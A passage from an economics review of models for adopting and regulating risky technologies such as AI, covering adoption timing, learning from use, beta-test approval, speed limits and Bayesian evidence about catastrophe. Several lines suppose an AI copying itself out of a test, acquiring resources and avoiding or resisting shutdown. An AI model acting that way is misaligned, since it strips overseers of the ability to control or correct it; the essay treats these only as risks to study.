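Delay also matters less when growth is fast. If the technology is safe and improves by 4.9% a year, most of its value lies in the distant future, and the planner loses only about 1% of the total by waiting 30 years. At 3% growth, the planner loses 9%.

The paradox is weak at moderate growth rates, where it amounts to half a year, and becomes strong only when growth is close to the discount rate.

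### The whole economy

Acemoglu and Lensman let the damage δ vary between sectors while α and η stay the same. The planner then adopts the new technology in every sector whose δ is below a threshold L, given by

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − QO/QN)/(μλη) − (QO/QN)/(ρ − gO).

The threshold rises as μ falls and as the new technology improves, so adoption is gradual and begins in the sectors where misuse would do least harm. As gN approaches the discount rate, the left side can stay finite only if L falls to α. The model's most extreme result is that, in this limit, no sector adopts if every sector's damage is at least as large as its output. This is because the benefits of a safe technology and the damage from a dangerous one both become almost infinite, but a delay hardly reduces the benefits.

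Adoption also speeds up over time. The amount by which L exceeds α depends mainly on 1/μ. Once μ is small, 1/μ grows by nearly λ a year, like money earning compound interest. Adoption eventually accelerates whatever the growth rates are, although the learning itself slows down. Acemoglu and Lensman call the path "typically" convex because the shape depends on how sectors differ. If they differ in how much they gain from the technology instead of how much damage it would do, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time. (Their 2023 working paper states the condition for acceleration the wrong way round, and the published version corrects it.)

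Their numerical example uses a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% with the old technology and two technologies that start out equally good. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. The initial belief that a disaster is coming is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. They take growth rates of 2.6% and 3.8% for the new technology from a McKinsey forecast of how much automation could add to American growth.

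They report that full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Solving their condition for other dates gives the path to full adoption.

| Share of sectors using the new technology | Year, with 2.6% growth | Year, with 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt | 18 | 9 |
| 25% | 29 | 37 |
| 50% | 35 | 48 |
| 75% | 40 | 54 |
| 100% | 43 | 59 |

With 2.6% growth, the first quarter of the economy takes 11 years to switch and the last quarter takes three to four. The faster-growing technology gets its first users nine years earlier but takes much longer to spread. This fits the paper's general result that faster growth reduces adoption only after some critical date.

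### Compared with choosing once

In the example sector, a planner who had to choose now or never would adopt the new technology. The old technology is worth 33.3 years of the sector's current output, while the new one is worth 36.7 years even if she could never withdraw it after a disaster. If she could withdraw it in half of all cases, as in the model, adopting now would be worth 43.8 years. Waiting 14.4 years raises the value to 47.9. The delay gives up about 4% of the value of a safe technology, but cuts the probability that the sector ever gets stuck from 10% to 2.4%.

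The next table gives the highest initial probability of a coming disaster at which she should adopt immediately.

| | 3% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses now or never, and can't withdraw | 24% | 38% |
| She can adopt at any time | 2.3% | 1.4% |

A planner with a single choice accepts more than ten times as much risk as one who can wait. A faster-growing technology makes her bolder but makes the planner who can wait more cautious, because that planner compares adopting today with adopting next year and loses only a year's gain by delaying. If the first planner could withdraw after a disaster in half of all cases, her cutoffs would rise to 39% and 56%, which would widen the difference.

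Acemoglu and Lensman say that gradual adoption is best because it enables more learning. This is slightly misleading, since the planner learns at the same speed whatever she does. She holds back because a disaster might arrive while the sector is safe, and she adopts once she has grown confident enough. Suppose instead she knew that every technology of this kind had a hazard rate of 2% a year, the same as the initial 20% × 10%. She would then learn nothing from a year without a disaster. Her choice today would be the same, but she would wait 89 years to adopt a technology with 3% growth and would never adopt one with 4%. Learning therefore leads her to adopt much sooner than she would if the danger were known and constant.

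### When firms decide

If a private firm in the worked sector expected to pay for damage of 1 instead of 2, it would adopt after 7.2 years with 3% growth and after 5.1 years with 4%. Faster growth would lead the firm to adopt sooner and the planner to wait longer, so the gap between their adoption dates would grow from about seven years to ten.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology before a disaster can close this gap if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. In the example sector, the tax would start at 55% of the old technology's output with 3% growth, or 110% with 4% growth, and would fall as confidence grew.

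A single tax rate for all sectors may not be enough, because it can delay adoption but can't change which firms go first. Social media companies, for example, might adopt early despite the tax because disinformation could be profitable for them even if it were disastrous for democracy. A regulator may do better to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others choose freely. The regulator would need some idea of where the damage would be greatest, but less detail than it would need to set a separate tax for every sector.

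### What the conclusions depend on

The growth paradox arises only if the damage increases with the technology's capabilities and exceeds its output. If the damage in the sector in the worked example stayed at its initial level of 2.2 times the old technology's current output, the planner would adopt after 5.4 years with 3% growth and after 3.0 years with 4%, so faster growth would mean earlier adoption. The working paper proves the same result for fixed damage in general, and faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many of the feared harms from AI do grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks, but defences may improve too, and the model leaves them out. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

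Risk neutrality matters most at the end of the adoption process. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, a disaster after full adoption would leave half of all sectors stuck, with damage averaging three times their output, so the economy's net output would be negative. A risk-neutral planner accepts this possibility once it is unlikely enough. If the damage reduces what people can consume, a planner with Jones's γ at 1 or above would never accept it, however unlikely, because her utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In year 43 of the slower-growth case, when the risk-neutral planner completes adoption, the risk-averse planner could let only about 70% of sectors use the new technology, and that share would fall as the technology improved. With γ above 1, her utility also has a ceiling, so the technology's benefits to her cannot be nearly infinite. Acemoglu and Lensman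 say they assumed risk neutrality for simplicity and that Jones's work shows how much risk aversion matters.

The results transfer poorly to extinction. The planner benefits from waiting because people unharmed by a disaster can learn from it. Holding back would protect nobody if an extinction event could happen whether or not society used the technology. If it could happen only through use, years without a disaster while the technology went unused would be no evidence that it was safe. The λ in the belief equation would then have to measure how often survivable signals arrive, which may be very different from the hazard rate of the catastrophe.

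The model's way of measuring harm doesn't suit extinction either. An extinct society produces nothing, while a stuck sector in the worked example has negative net output, so extinction would count as the milder outcome. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in a footnote that they assume people trade consumption against damage at a constant one-to-one rate, and that according to Jones this may not hold for existential risk. Their example starts from a survey about existential risk, but its adoption dates apply to harms that society survives.

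When Acemoglu and Lensman's working paper came out in July 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen listed several counterpoints in a blog post. A rival country with worse safety procedures might go ahead with the technology, and a central regulator might make it riskier by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. The first point challenges the assumption that sectors are safe if they keep using the old technology while they wait. If a rival's disaster could cross borders, those sectors would suffer too, so they would have less reason to hold back.

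Cowen also pointed out that selective early use may help people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it does not, mainly for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans, who assumes that learning requires use, calls such learning before widespread use "lab learning". If the planner learned nothing while the technology was unused, she would still put the probability of a disaster at 20% after 14.4 years of waiting. She might then do better to let a few sectors try the technology early, which Acemoglu and Lensman leave to future research.

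## Learning that comes from using the technology

The planner in Gans's two-period model learns only by using the technology. In each period she chooses x, the share of all possible uses that society adopts. Full adoption brings a benefit of b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful and also does damage of d. Since d is greater than b, the planner would abandon the technology if she knew it was harmful. If the technology is harmful, she finds out before the second period with probability x1, the share she adopted in the first. She values the second period at δ times the first.

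The more she uses the technology in the first period, the more reassured she is if no harm occurs. If μ starts at 20%, it falls to 11% when she adopts half of the possible uses and sees no harm, and to zero when she adopts them all.

The examples below use b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who will never learn adopts the technology if μ is below b/d, which is 25% here. Gans calls planners below this threshold optimists and those above it pessimists.

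### Adopting in order to find out

If society can withdraw the technology after bad news, the calculation is the same as in the earlier example, where damage of 3 gave a cutoff of 49%. Full adoption is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, which is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or 39% with damage of 4. (Gans's 2024 manuscript prints d − δb in the denominator, which would give 61%, but his stated payoffs imply a plus sign.) A planner who puts μ at 30% expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but the 70% chance of finding that the technology is safe and using it again is worth 0.63 today, so she adopts it.

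A small trial wouldn't help her. If she adopted 10% of the possible uses and saw no harm, she would still put μ at 28%, which is too high to continue. The trial would carry an expected loss and wouldn't change her decision. A first period without harm can change her decision only if she adopts at least 22% of the uses. Beyond that point, the evidence from each extra use is worth more than the expected loss it adds, so she adopts all of them.

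Now suppose society can't withdraw, so that second-period use can never be lower than x1. If the planner adopts everything in the second period unless she sees harm, her expected welfare is

(x1 + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x1(1 − x1).

The second term is the value of learning. Bad news helps the planner only if she receives it, which has probability x1 when the technology is harmful, and only for the uses she hasn't yet committed to, 1 − x1. The product of the two is largest at one half. The first term pulls optimists above one half and pessimists below it, and the best choice is

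x1 = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2μδ(d − b)),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and beats never adopting. (The formula in the manuscript again doesn't match its payoffs.)

| Probability of harm | First-period use if she never learns | If she learns from use and can withdraw | If she learns from use and can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 26% | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
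| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimist at 20% cuts her use from 1 to 0.69, so that some uses are still uncommitted if she gets bad news. The pessimist at 26% would refuse the technology if she couldn't learn, but because she can, she adopts nearly half of it. This is worth 0.12 to her, compared with zero for never adopting. Above about 29%, no trial is worthwhile.

Gans compares this with lab learning, which doesn't depend on use, and sums up how each kind changes first-period use.

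| | Society can withdraw | Society can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | More use | Less use for optimists, more for pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Less use for optimists, no change for pessimists |

In the top left cell, an optimist would adopt everything anyway, so learning gives her another reason to adopt but doesn't change her decision. It changes the decision only for pessimists with μ between 25% and 39%. In the bottom right cell, an optimist with μ at 20% holds off completely if the lab has more than a 37% chance of finding the harm.

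The row that applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Chatbots might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later help them by giving everyone a personal tutor. A short trial could detect the discouragement and miss the later benefit. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but still change behaviour once everyone uses it.

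Gans also points out that learning is worth less if society has other ways to limit the damage. With μ at 20% and a technology that society can withdraw, learning from use is worth 0.54. If better cyber defences reduced d from 4 to 3, it would be worth only 0.36. Learning is also worth less if society has nothing to switch to. The nuclear industry, for example, found it hard to change course after military criteria shaped the early choice of reactor designs. Gans therefore suggests funding several kinds of AI research, including ones that companies currently neglect. Because countries can learn from one another's mistakes, each has a reason to let others go first, so there may be too little experimentation.

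### Evidence that arrives too late

The planner in this model always reaches the second period. To see how much depends on that, suppose society's welfare without the technology is 3 per period, and that full adoption of a harmful technology wipes it out for one period. The net loss is the same as before, since b − d is −3. If society survives and withdraws the technology, full adoption is worth

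1.9 × (1 − μ) − 3μ,

and the cutoff is again 39%. If the harm is extinction, society also loses the second period, which is worth 2.7 today. Full adoption is then worth

1.9 × (1 − μ) − 5.7μ,

and the cutoff falls to 25%, exactly the same as for a planner who never learns.

In the fatal version, any sign of harm would kill her, so she could not act on it. Reaching the second period proves that the technology is safe, but she would have continued using it anyway.

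The next table gives the highest μ at which she should try the technology if a harmful one only sometimes reveals its harm in a survivable way. The last column assumes that society could keep using a safe technology forever, with the same discount factor of 0.9.

| Chance that society survives the first harm | Cutoff with two periods | Cutoff with an endless future |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 77% |
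| 90% | 37% | 64% |
| 50% | 30% | 38% |
| 0% | 25% | 25% |

A longer future makes a survivable trial far more attractive, because society has longer to benefit from a technology that turns out to be safe. It does not make a trial more attractive if the trial is fatal whenever the technology is harmful, because extinction would also mean losing the extra years.

Gans largely avoids this objection by restricting his subject to harms that are "not unprecedented in recent history", such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He adds in a footnote that worries about catastrophe mostly concern AGI and not today's systems, which he regards as tools for prediction.

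That defence of the paper is fair, but it limits how a regulator can use the paper. If a single AI system might both spread misinformation and cause a catastrophe, releasing it to learn about the first danger also exposes society to the second. In the two-period example, a planner who puts the probability of ordinary, reversible harm at 30% gains 0.43 by adopting, but a separate 7% chance of extinction would cancel that gain.

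### Testing on a few people first

The pessimist in Gans's model runs a trial that covers almost half of all possible uses. She needs such a large trial because Gans assumes that the chance of noticing harm rises in proportion to use. In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, but his formal model gives little support for keeping them small.

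*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) has a better model for that purpose. A developer can release an AI system to everyone or first run a beta test with a limited group of users. A test on n people reveals the risks with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers needed to reveal them for certain. Because α is below 1, each additional tester raises that probability by less than the one before.

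In Gans's model, a planner who thinks harm is as likely as not would refuse the technology even if she could withdraw it later. Suppose instead that testing the technology on a share x of the population reveals whether it is harmful with probability x^α. With the same payoffs, testing costs x today and has probability x^α of leading to a gain worth 0.45. If α is 0.5, she does best to test about 5% of the population, which gives her a 22% chance of learning the truth. If α is 0.1, she tests 3% and has a 71% chance. If testing has no fixed cost, some testing is always worthwhile when the technology looks too risky to release but might turn out to be safe.

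Guerreiro and his co-authors say people once found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about its dangers to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026. In their economic model, however, a developer runs such a test only if it would suffer some of the harm itself. A developer immune to the harm would release to everyone at once.

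Taxing developers for the harm they cause works poorly when they are more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose the regulator puts the probability of harm at 50% and the developer puts it at 10%. If harm would cause damage of 4 per unit of use, and the developer must pay for it when it occurs, the regulator expects a bill of 2 per unit and the developer expects 0.4. A developer that earns 1 per unit therefore releases the system to everyone. The regulator could instead collect a tax in advance based on her own estimate. But the right tax also depends on the developer's beliefs, because they affect how widely it wants to test the system, and a developer can lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

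Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour approval in two stages. The regulator caps the number of testers, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. She doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer more optimistic than she is will use the full number of testers. The scheme also works when the developer couldn't pay for the damage. It resembles the regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials with a limited number of users, that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted since 2015.

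This conclusion depends on how economists set up the problem. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient. They favoured combining mandatory tests with liability when testing was cheap.

They also treat irreversible release too simply, by giving the second period no weight. This makes testing worthless and leaves the regulator with only the choice of whether to allow release. But even if testers can never give up a technology, everyone else can still avoid it. In the example with α = 0.5, a test on about 1.3% of the population would be worthwhile even if those people could never stop using the technology.

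A more serious limitation is that these models assume that damage is proportional to the number of users. This is reasonable for misinformation, where a system with a thousand users does much less harm than one with a million. It is a poor assumption for an AI that could copy itself out of the test or help a single tester make a pathogen, because a small test of such a system might be just as dangerous as a full release.

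### Why a cap can protect better than a tax

Developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do, and a regulator may not even know what developers are likely to discover. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for rules that work reasonably well whatever a company learns. In the paper, the company learns only by advancing the technology, for example by training larger models, and no one can undo an advance. The company always wants to go further than an equally confident regulator would. The regulator judges each rule by its worst possible result across all the ways the company might learn.

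The best rule combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard quota on how far the company can develop the technology. Below the quota, the company pays nothing extra for further development, so it stops if it receives bad enough news. The company is more eager to continue than the regulator, so whenever it chooses to stop, the regulator would also want it to. The company must stop when it reaches the quota, however confident it is.

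Suppose the company and society each gain l from using a technology at level l if it is safe. If it is dangerous, the company loses l and society loses l + l². Both are initially 80% confident that it is safe, and the highest possible level is 20. Leaving the fee aside, society's expected gain is 0.6l − 0.2l², which is largest at l = 1.5. A quota at that level guarantees society an expected gain of at least 0.45, whatever the company learns. With no rule at all, a company that learned nothing would go straight to level 20, giving society an expected loss of 68.

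A company that is 80% confident the technology is safe expects to earn 0.6 per level, so a tax of 0.7 per level would deter it if it learned nothing more. But suppose early research will either prove the technology dangerous or raise the company's confidence to 86%. There is a 93% chance of the second result, after which the company expects to earn 0.72 per level, so it pays the tax and goes to level 20, the highest. Society's expected loss is 39, and the tax raises only 13. If the technology had no highest level, the loss would have no limit.

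A constant tax below 0.6 wouldn't restrain even a company that learned nothing. A higher constant tax would stop that company from starting, so no constant tax guarantees society any gain. A tax that rises steeply enough can prevent the disaster, but only by working much like a quota.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the worst way for a company to learn is through the absence of bad news. Each stage without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, just enough that it finds the next stage worth the risk, even though society would not. They think this pattern is natural for technologies that can cause rare, extreme harms such as pandemics or AI catastrophes.

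A quota that never changed would also hold back technologies that turned out to be safe. In this model, the regulator should raise or lower the quota as her own beliefs change, so her expertise is valuable even though the company knows more.

### Speed limits

Quotas of this kind control how far a technology advances. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo add learning by waiting, which can interact with learning from use. A side effect might become visible only after many people have used a technology and several years have passed, or a later discovery might change the meaning of earlier test results. The regulator must decide how far the technology may advance by each date.

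Their first theorem is that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guarantee, whatever the company learns and however much keener than society it is to take risks. At each date, the regulator works out how far she would advance the technology herself, given the evidence so far, and forbids anyone to go further. A company may go more slowly if its private information makes it want to keep its options open. Society gains at least as much from that caution as the company does, so the regulator has no reason to object.

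Gans's numbers show where such a limit might lie. Suppose society can't withdraw the technology, and that use and lab research each have an independent chance of revealing harm before the second period.

| Chance that the lab finds a harm | First-period limit if μ is 20% | First-period limit if μ is 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 47% |
| 30% | 55% | 25% |
| 50% | 37% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

With μ at 20% and a 50% chance that the lab finds a harm, the regulator would allow 37% of possible uses in the first period. In the second, she would allow all uses if no harm had appeared and freeze use at 37% if one had. Better lab research lowers the first-period limit because she no longer needs to put as many people at risk to learn whether the technology is harmful.

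The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to her policy. A policy is time-consistent if she never has a reason to change the rest of it, whatever has happened so far. A policy can fail this test in three ways. The company might speed up or slow down to influence later rules, the regulator might rule out some of the dangers that justified the policy, or she might no longer want to do what she announced once the technology has advanced.

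Suppose a regulator promised to pay a company for developing a technology all the way up to the limit. The policy might still give the best guarantee at the start. But halfway to the limit, the regulator would want to cancel the payment, because without it the company would be more willing to stop after bad news. A simple speed limit involves no such promises. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee across everything the company might learn or want.

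Time-consistency matters for AI because governments change and companies lobby. But the theorem shows only that a regulator who wants the best for society would keep to the limit. It doesn't show that a government would resist pressure to raise the limit or could detect a company that broke it. The paper leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

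### The case for gradual release

Some AI developers defend releasing their systems early as the best way to learn. Guerreiro and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, as well as long-term risks that are hard to imagine precisely. He thought the only way to deal with these risks was to "ship product and learn".

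This argument has the same logic as Gans's model and is strongest for harms that spread with use and that a company can stop by withdrawing or changing its product. Fraud and misinformation often fit this description. Cyberattacks do too if defenders can repair the damage, but a company can't recall a biological weapon that someone has already made with its product's help.

The long-term risks are harder to judge. Nobody can design a laboratory test for a danger that nobody has imagined, which favours learning from use. But people also can't be sure that the first appearance of such a danger will be survivable, and without that assurance the chance to learn is no longer an extra reason to release the system.

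Learning from use doesn't justify unlimited release either. In the models where society can't withdraw a technology, the planner usually doesn't allow some uses. The case for gradual release also depends on the developer being willing to stop, which is one reason Guerreiro et al. and Koh and Sanguanmoo both give a regulator control over the next step.

Experience so far gives the developers some support. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This is reasonable evidence about harms that would have appeared by then, but weaker evidence about rare and extreme harms. In their 2024 paper, they explain how the same lack of significant harm could make a developer overconfident.

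## How fast evidence settles the probability of catastrophe

The lack of serious harm from AI so far is reassuring only if a dangerous AI would probably have caused some by now. The case for waiting likewise depends on whether a dangerous AI would produce evidence of the danger. In the earlier example, Jones's planner would wait almost 40 years to learn for certain whether AI is dangerous, but the example assumed that she would get an answer. How long she would have to wait depends on what evidence she can collect.

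### Years without a catastrophe

Suppose a technology is either safe or has a constant hazard rate of λ a year while people use it. A safe technology always gets through t years without a catastrophe, and a dangerous one does so with probability e^(−λt). The odds of danger are the probability that the technology is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. By Bayes' rule, after t quiet years they are

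initial odds × e^(−λt).

This is Acemoglu and Lensman's belief equation, written in odds. The odds halve every 0.69/λ years. In the table below, the planner starts with a 10% probability that the technology is dangerous.

| Hazard rate if dangerous | Time for the odds to halve | Probability of danger after ten quiet years | Quiet years until the probability is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 1.4 years | 0.07% | 5 |
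| 10% a year | 7 years | 3.9% | 24 |
| 1% a year | 69 years | 9.1% | 240 |
| 0.1% a year | 693 years | 9.9% | 2,400 |

A hazard rate of 1% a year implies a 63% chance of human extinction within a century, but ten years of survival barely distinguish it from a rate of zero. Four years of survival rule out only hazard rates above 75% a year at the usual 95% confidence level.

This evidence is also dangerous to collect. After a time t without catastrophe, the odds that the technology is dangerous are multiplied by e^(−λt), which equals the chance of surviving that long if it is dangerous. To cut the odds to a tenth of their initial value, society must live through a period that it would have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving if the technology were dangerous.

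A planner who doesn't know λ faces a similar problem. Suppose her prior over λ is exponential with a mean of 1% a year, so she thinks low hazard rates are more likely than high ones. After t years without a catastrophe, her mean estimate is 1/(100 + t), so it takes a century to halve. Such years soon rule out the highest hazard rates but provide little evidence against lower ones.

If harm takes time to appear, she learns even less. A technology whose damage shows up only after 20 years looks safe for the first 20, whatever its hazard rate. Climate policy faces such delays. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018), the best carbon price tends to rise with income, but it stops following it as society learns about severe impacts or sees that they haven't happened.

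Some philosophers doubt that survival is evidence. Nobody is left to observe an extinction, so people always see a history without one, however dangerous their world was. On this view, called "anthropic shadow", survivors underestimate the risk. One reply is to count the survivors. Suppose 100 worlds adopt a technology that is dangerous in ten of them, with a hazard rate of 10% a year. After 24 years, people are still alive in all 90 safe worlds and in about one dangerous world. These worlds all have the same clean record, but only about one in 91 is dangerous, which matches the formula. The anthropic shadow argument works better for near misses. If half of all serious accidents in dangerous worlds ended in extinction, the survivors' records would contain accidents at only half the true rate.

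### Accidents that people survive

The planner learns much faster if dangerous systems also cause smaller accidents. Suppose they cause survivable incidents at a rate of 0.5 a year, while safe systems cause them at 0.1 a year. Each incident then multiplies the odds of danger by 5, and each quiet year multiplies them by e^(−0.5)/e^(−0.1), or 0.67. After n incidents in t years, the odds are

initial odds × 5ⁿ × e^(−0.4t).

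One incident every four years leaves them roughly unchanged. The next table again starts from a 10% probability of danger.

| Incidents in ten years | Probability of danger | How often this happens if AI is dangerous | How often this happens if AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1% | 37% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 3% | 37% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 8% | 18% |
| 3 | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| 4 | 56% | 18% | 2% |
| 5 or more | 86% or higher | 56% | 0.4% |

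In the earlier AI example, dangerous AI carries a 40% risk of extinction, and the cutoff after ten years of ordinary growth is 4.0%. The planner should therefore adopt AI if the probability that it is dangerous is below about 10%, as it would be after two or fewer incidents. She would refuse a dangerous AI 88% of the time and adopt a safe one 92% of the time. Ten years of incident reports would be worth as much to her as the test with alarm rates of 90% and 10%, and would raise her expected welfare from 328 to 333. But the incidents would have to come from laboratories or limited use, because she hasn't adopted AI yet.

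### Learning about the climate

The planner in that example knows how often each kind of system causes incidents. Climate economists have studied cases where the link between the evidence and the danger is less clear.

In *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, Kelly and Kolstad (1999) model a planner who doesn't know how much heat the oceans can absorb. She learns from temperature records, but random weather makes the trend hard to see. According to Kelly and Tan's (2013) summary in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, she needs about 90 years to learn the answer.

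Kelly and Tan ask whether a planner can rule out the worst cases sooner. In their model, next year's warming is

β1 × this year's warming + β2 × x + random weather,

where x is the number of times greenhouse gas concentrations have doubled since preindustrial times. One doubling eventually causes warming of β2/(1 − β1). The planner knows that β2 is about 0.97 and has to learn β1. Her best guess is 0.65, which implies 2.8°C of warming. But a β1 of 0.81 would imply about 5°C, and 0.9 would imply almost 10°C. Small errors in β1 therefore produce a fat tail, meaning extreme outcomes whose probability falls slowly as they become more extreme.

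At first, the planner sees a 17% chance that a doubling of atmospheric CO2 will cause at least 4.26°C of warming. On average, she needs about nine years of new temperature data to reject this possibility with 99% confidence, and 15 years to reject it with 99.9% confidence. Adding a slowly warming ocean to the model lengthens these times to 16 and 24 years. Learning the true amount of warming from a doubling to within 5% takes about 80 years.

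A rough calculation explains the difference. With warming of 0.8°C and typical weather shocks of 0.11°C, ten years of data reduce the standard deviation of her estimate of β1 from about 0.13 to 0.04. Warming of 4.26°C requires a β1 of 0.77, which after those ten years is three standard deviations above her best guess. She needs a standard deviation of 0.01 to know the eventual warming to within 5%, and reaching that takes about 17 times as much information.

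Learning this fast halves the initial cut in emissions. A planner who would never learn would emit 38% less at the start than one who knew that the best guess was right. A planner who expects to learn emits only 19% less, because she has time to correct a mistake. If a doubling of CO2 turns out to cause 5°C of warming, her emissions are within 1% of the ideal level after 14 years. They then stay slightly below it for decades to make up for her early emissions.

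This result depends on ordinary years providing evidence about extreme warming. Every temperature reading helps the planner estimate β1, which also determines the worst case. She learns more slowly if the climate is more sensitive, and may need 90 years or more to reject the tail of extreme warming if it is very sensitive. Real scientists had a harder task than this planner, and their estimates of climate sensitivity barely narrowed for decades.

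A second unknown makes learning much slower. In *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, Leach (2004) models a planner who is uncertain about both how persistent temperature is and how it responds to carbon, and finds that learning may then take thousands of years.

The reason is that different combinations of β1 and β2 can fit the same data. If warming and x both grow by 3% a year, for example, a β1 of 0.65 with a β2 of 0.97 fits the warming trend as well as a β1 of 0.95 with a β2 of 0.20. The first pair implies eventual warming of 2.8°C and the second about 4°C.

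Only random fluctuations in the weather can distinguish the two pairs. After an unusually hot year, a third of the excess heat disappears within a year under the first pair, but only a twentieth does under the second. These fluctuations are tiny compared with the trend. With warming of 1°C and the same weather shocks as before, a planner who has to rely on the fluctuations needs almost 50 times as many years to estimate β1 equally well.

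### When safe and dangerous systems look alike

AI presents a similar difficulty, because the planner may not know whether a dangerous system would cause early incidents. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous system would cause incidents at the same low rate as a safe one until it caused a catastrophe. Ten quiet years then reduce the probability of danger from 10% to 5.4%, instead of to 0.2%. More quiet years can never bring it below 5.3%, because the planner cannot rule out a dangerous system that looks safe.

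If she ignores this possibility, more evidence can take her further from the truth. By 1984, improved atmospheric models had lowered projections of how much industrial chemicals would damage the ozone layer. A year later, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The models had left out reactions on the surface of particles in polar clouds. New information may also have misled researchers for a time about the West Antarctic ice sheet and about future population and energy use.

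The incident model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose AI is dangerous but causes only 0.05 incidents a year, while the planner still believes that a dangerous system would cause 0.5. She then has a 61% chance of seeing no incidents in ten years and concluding that the probability of danger is 0.2%. Another decade without incidents would make her more confident that AI is safe. If she had allowed even a 10% chance that a dangerous system would look safe, her estimate could never have fallen below 1.1%.

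### What would change forecasters' minds

In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to look for evidence that would settle their disagreement (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the two groups debated and helped come up with about 250 possible questions whose answers might change their minds. They then made forecasts on 37 questions, all but one of which would have an answer by 2030.

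At the start, the median concerned participant saw a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, these forecasts were 20% and 0.12%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between opponents was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Ten unrelated questions of this quality might close 40% of the gap. But many of the questions overlap, and the researchers didn't ask what participants would think after several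 surprises.

The table shows median forecasts for some of the questions. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group: chance of event | Their risk forecast if it happens / doesn't | Sceptics: chance of event | Their risk forecast if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
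| A warning shot | 17% | 32% / 22% | 3% | 0.25% / 0.1% |
| Two warning shots, the second deadlier | 5% | 17% / 23% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| Researchers solve alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

In ten-minute forecasts about two warning shots, the concerned group thought that such events would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more precise version of the question, they thought the events would leave it at only 17%. They may have decided that many deaths would push governments to act. A disaster can reveal that AI is more dangerous than people thought and still make a later catastrophe less likely, but the planner's odds formula covers only what the disaster reveals.

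Very little of this evidence would change a decision made with Jones's cutoff of 4.9%. No answer to any of the 37 questions would raise the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe above 1.3%. Only a solution to alignment would bring the median concerned participant's probability below the cutoff, and that would make AI safer, not just reveal how dangerous it already was. The comparison is rough because participants forecast the risk by 2100, not the risk from a single decision to adopt AI. But a planner with either group's beliefs would have little reason to wait until 2030 for the answer to any one of these questions.

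This is partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%. Beliefs also affect how people interpret evidence. Someone who fears AI may imagine a system that resists a powerful government's attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless event that technically meets the same definition.

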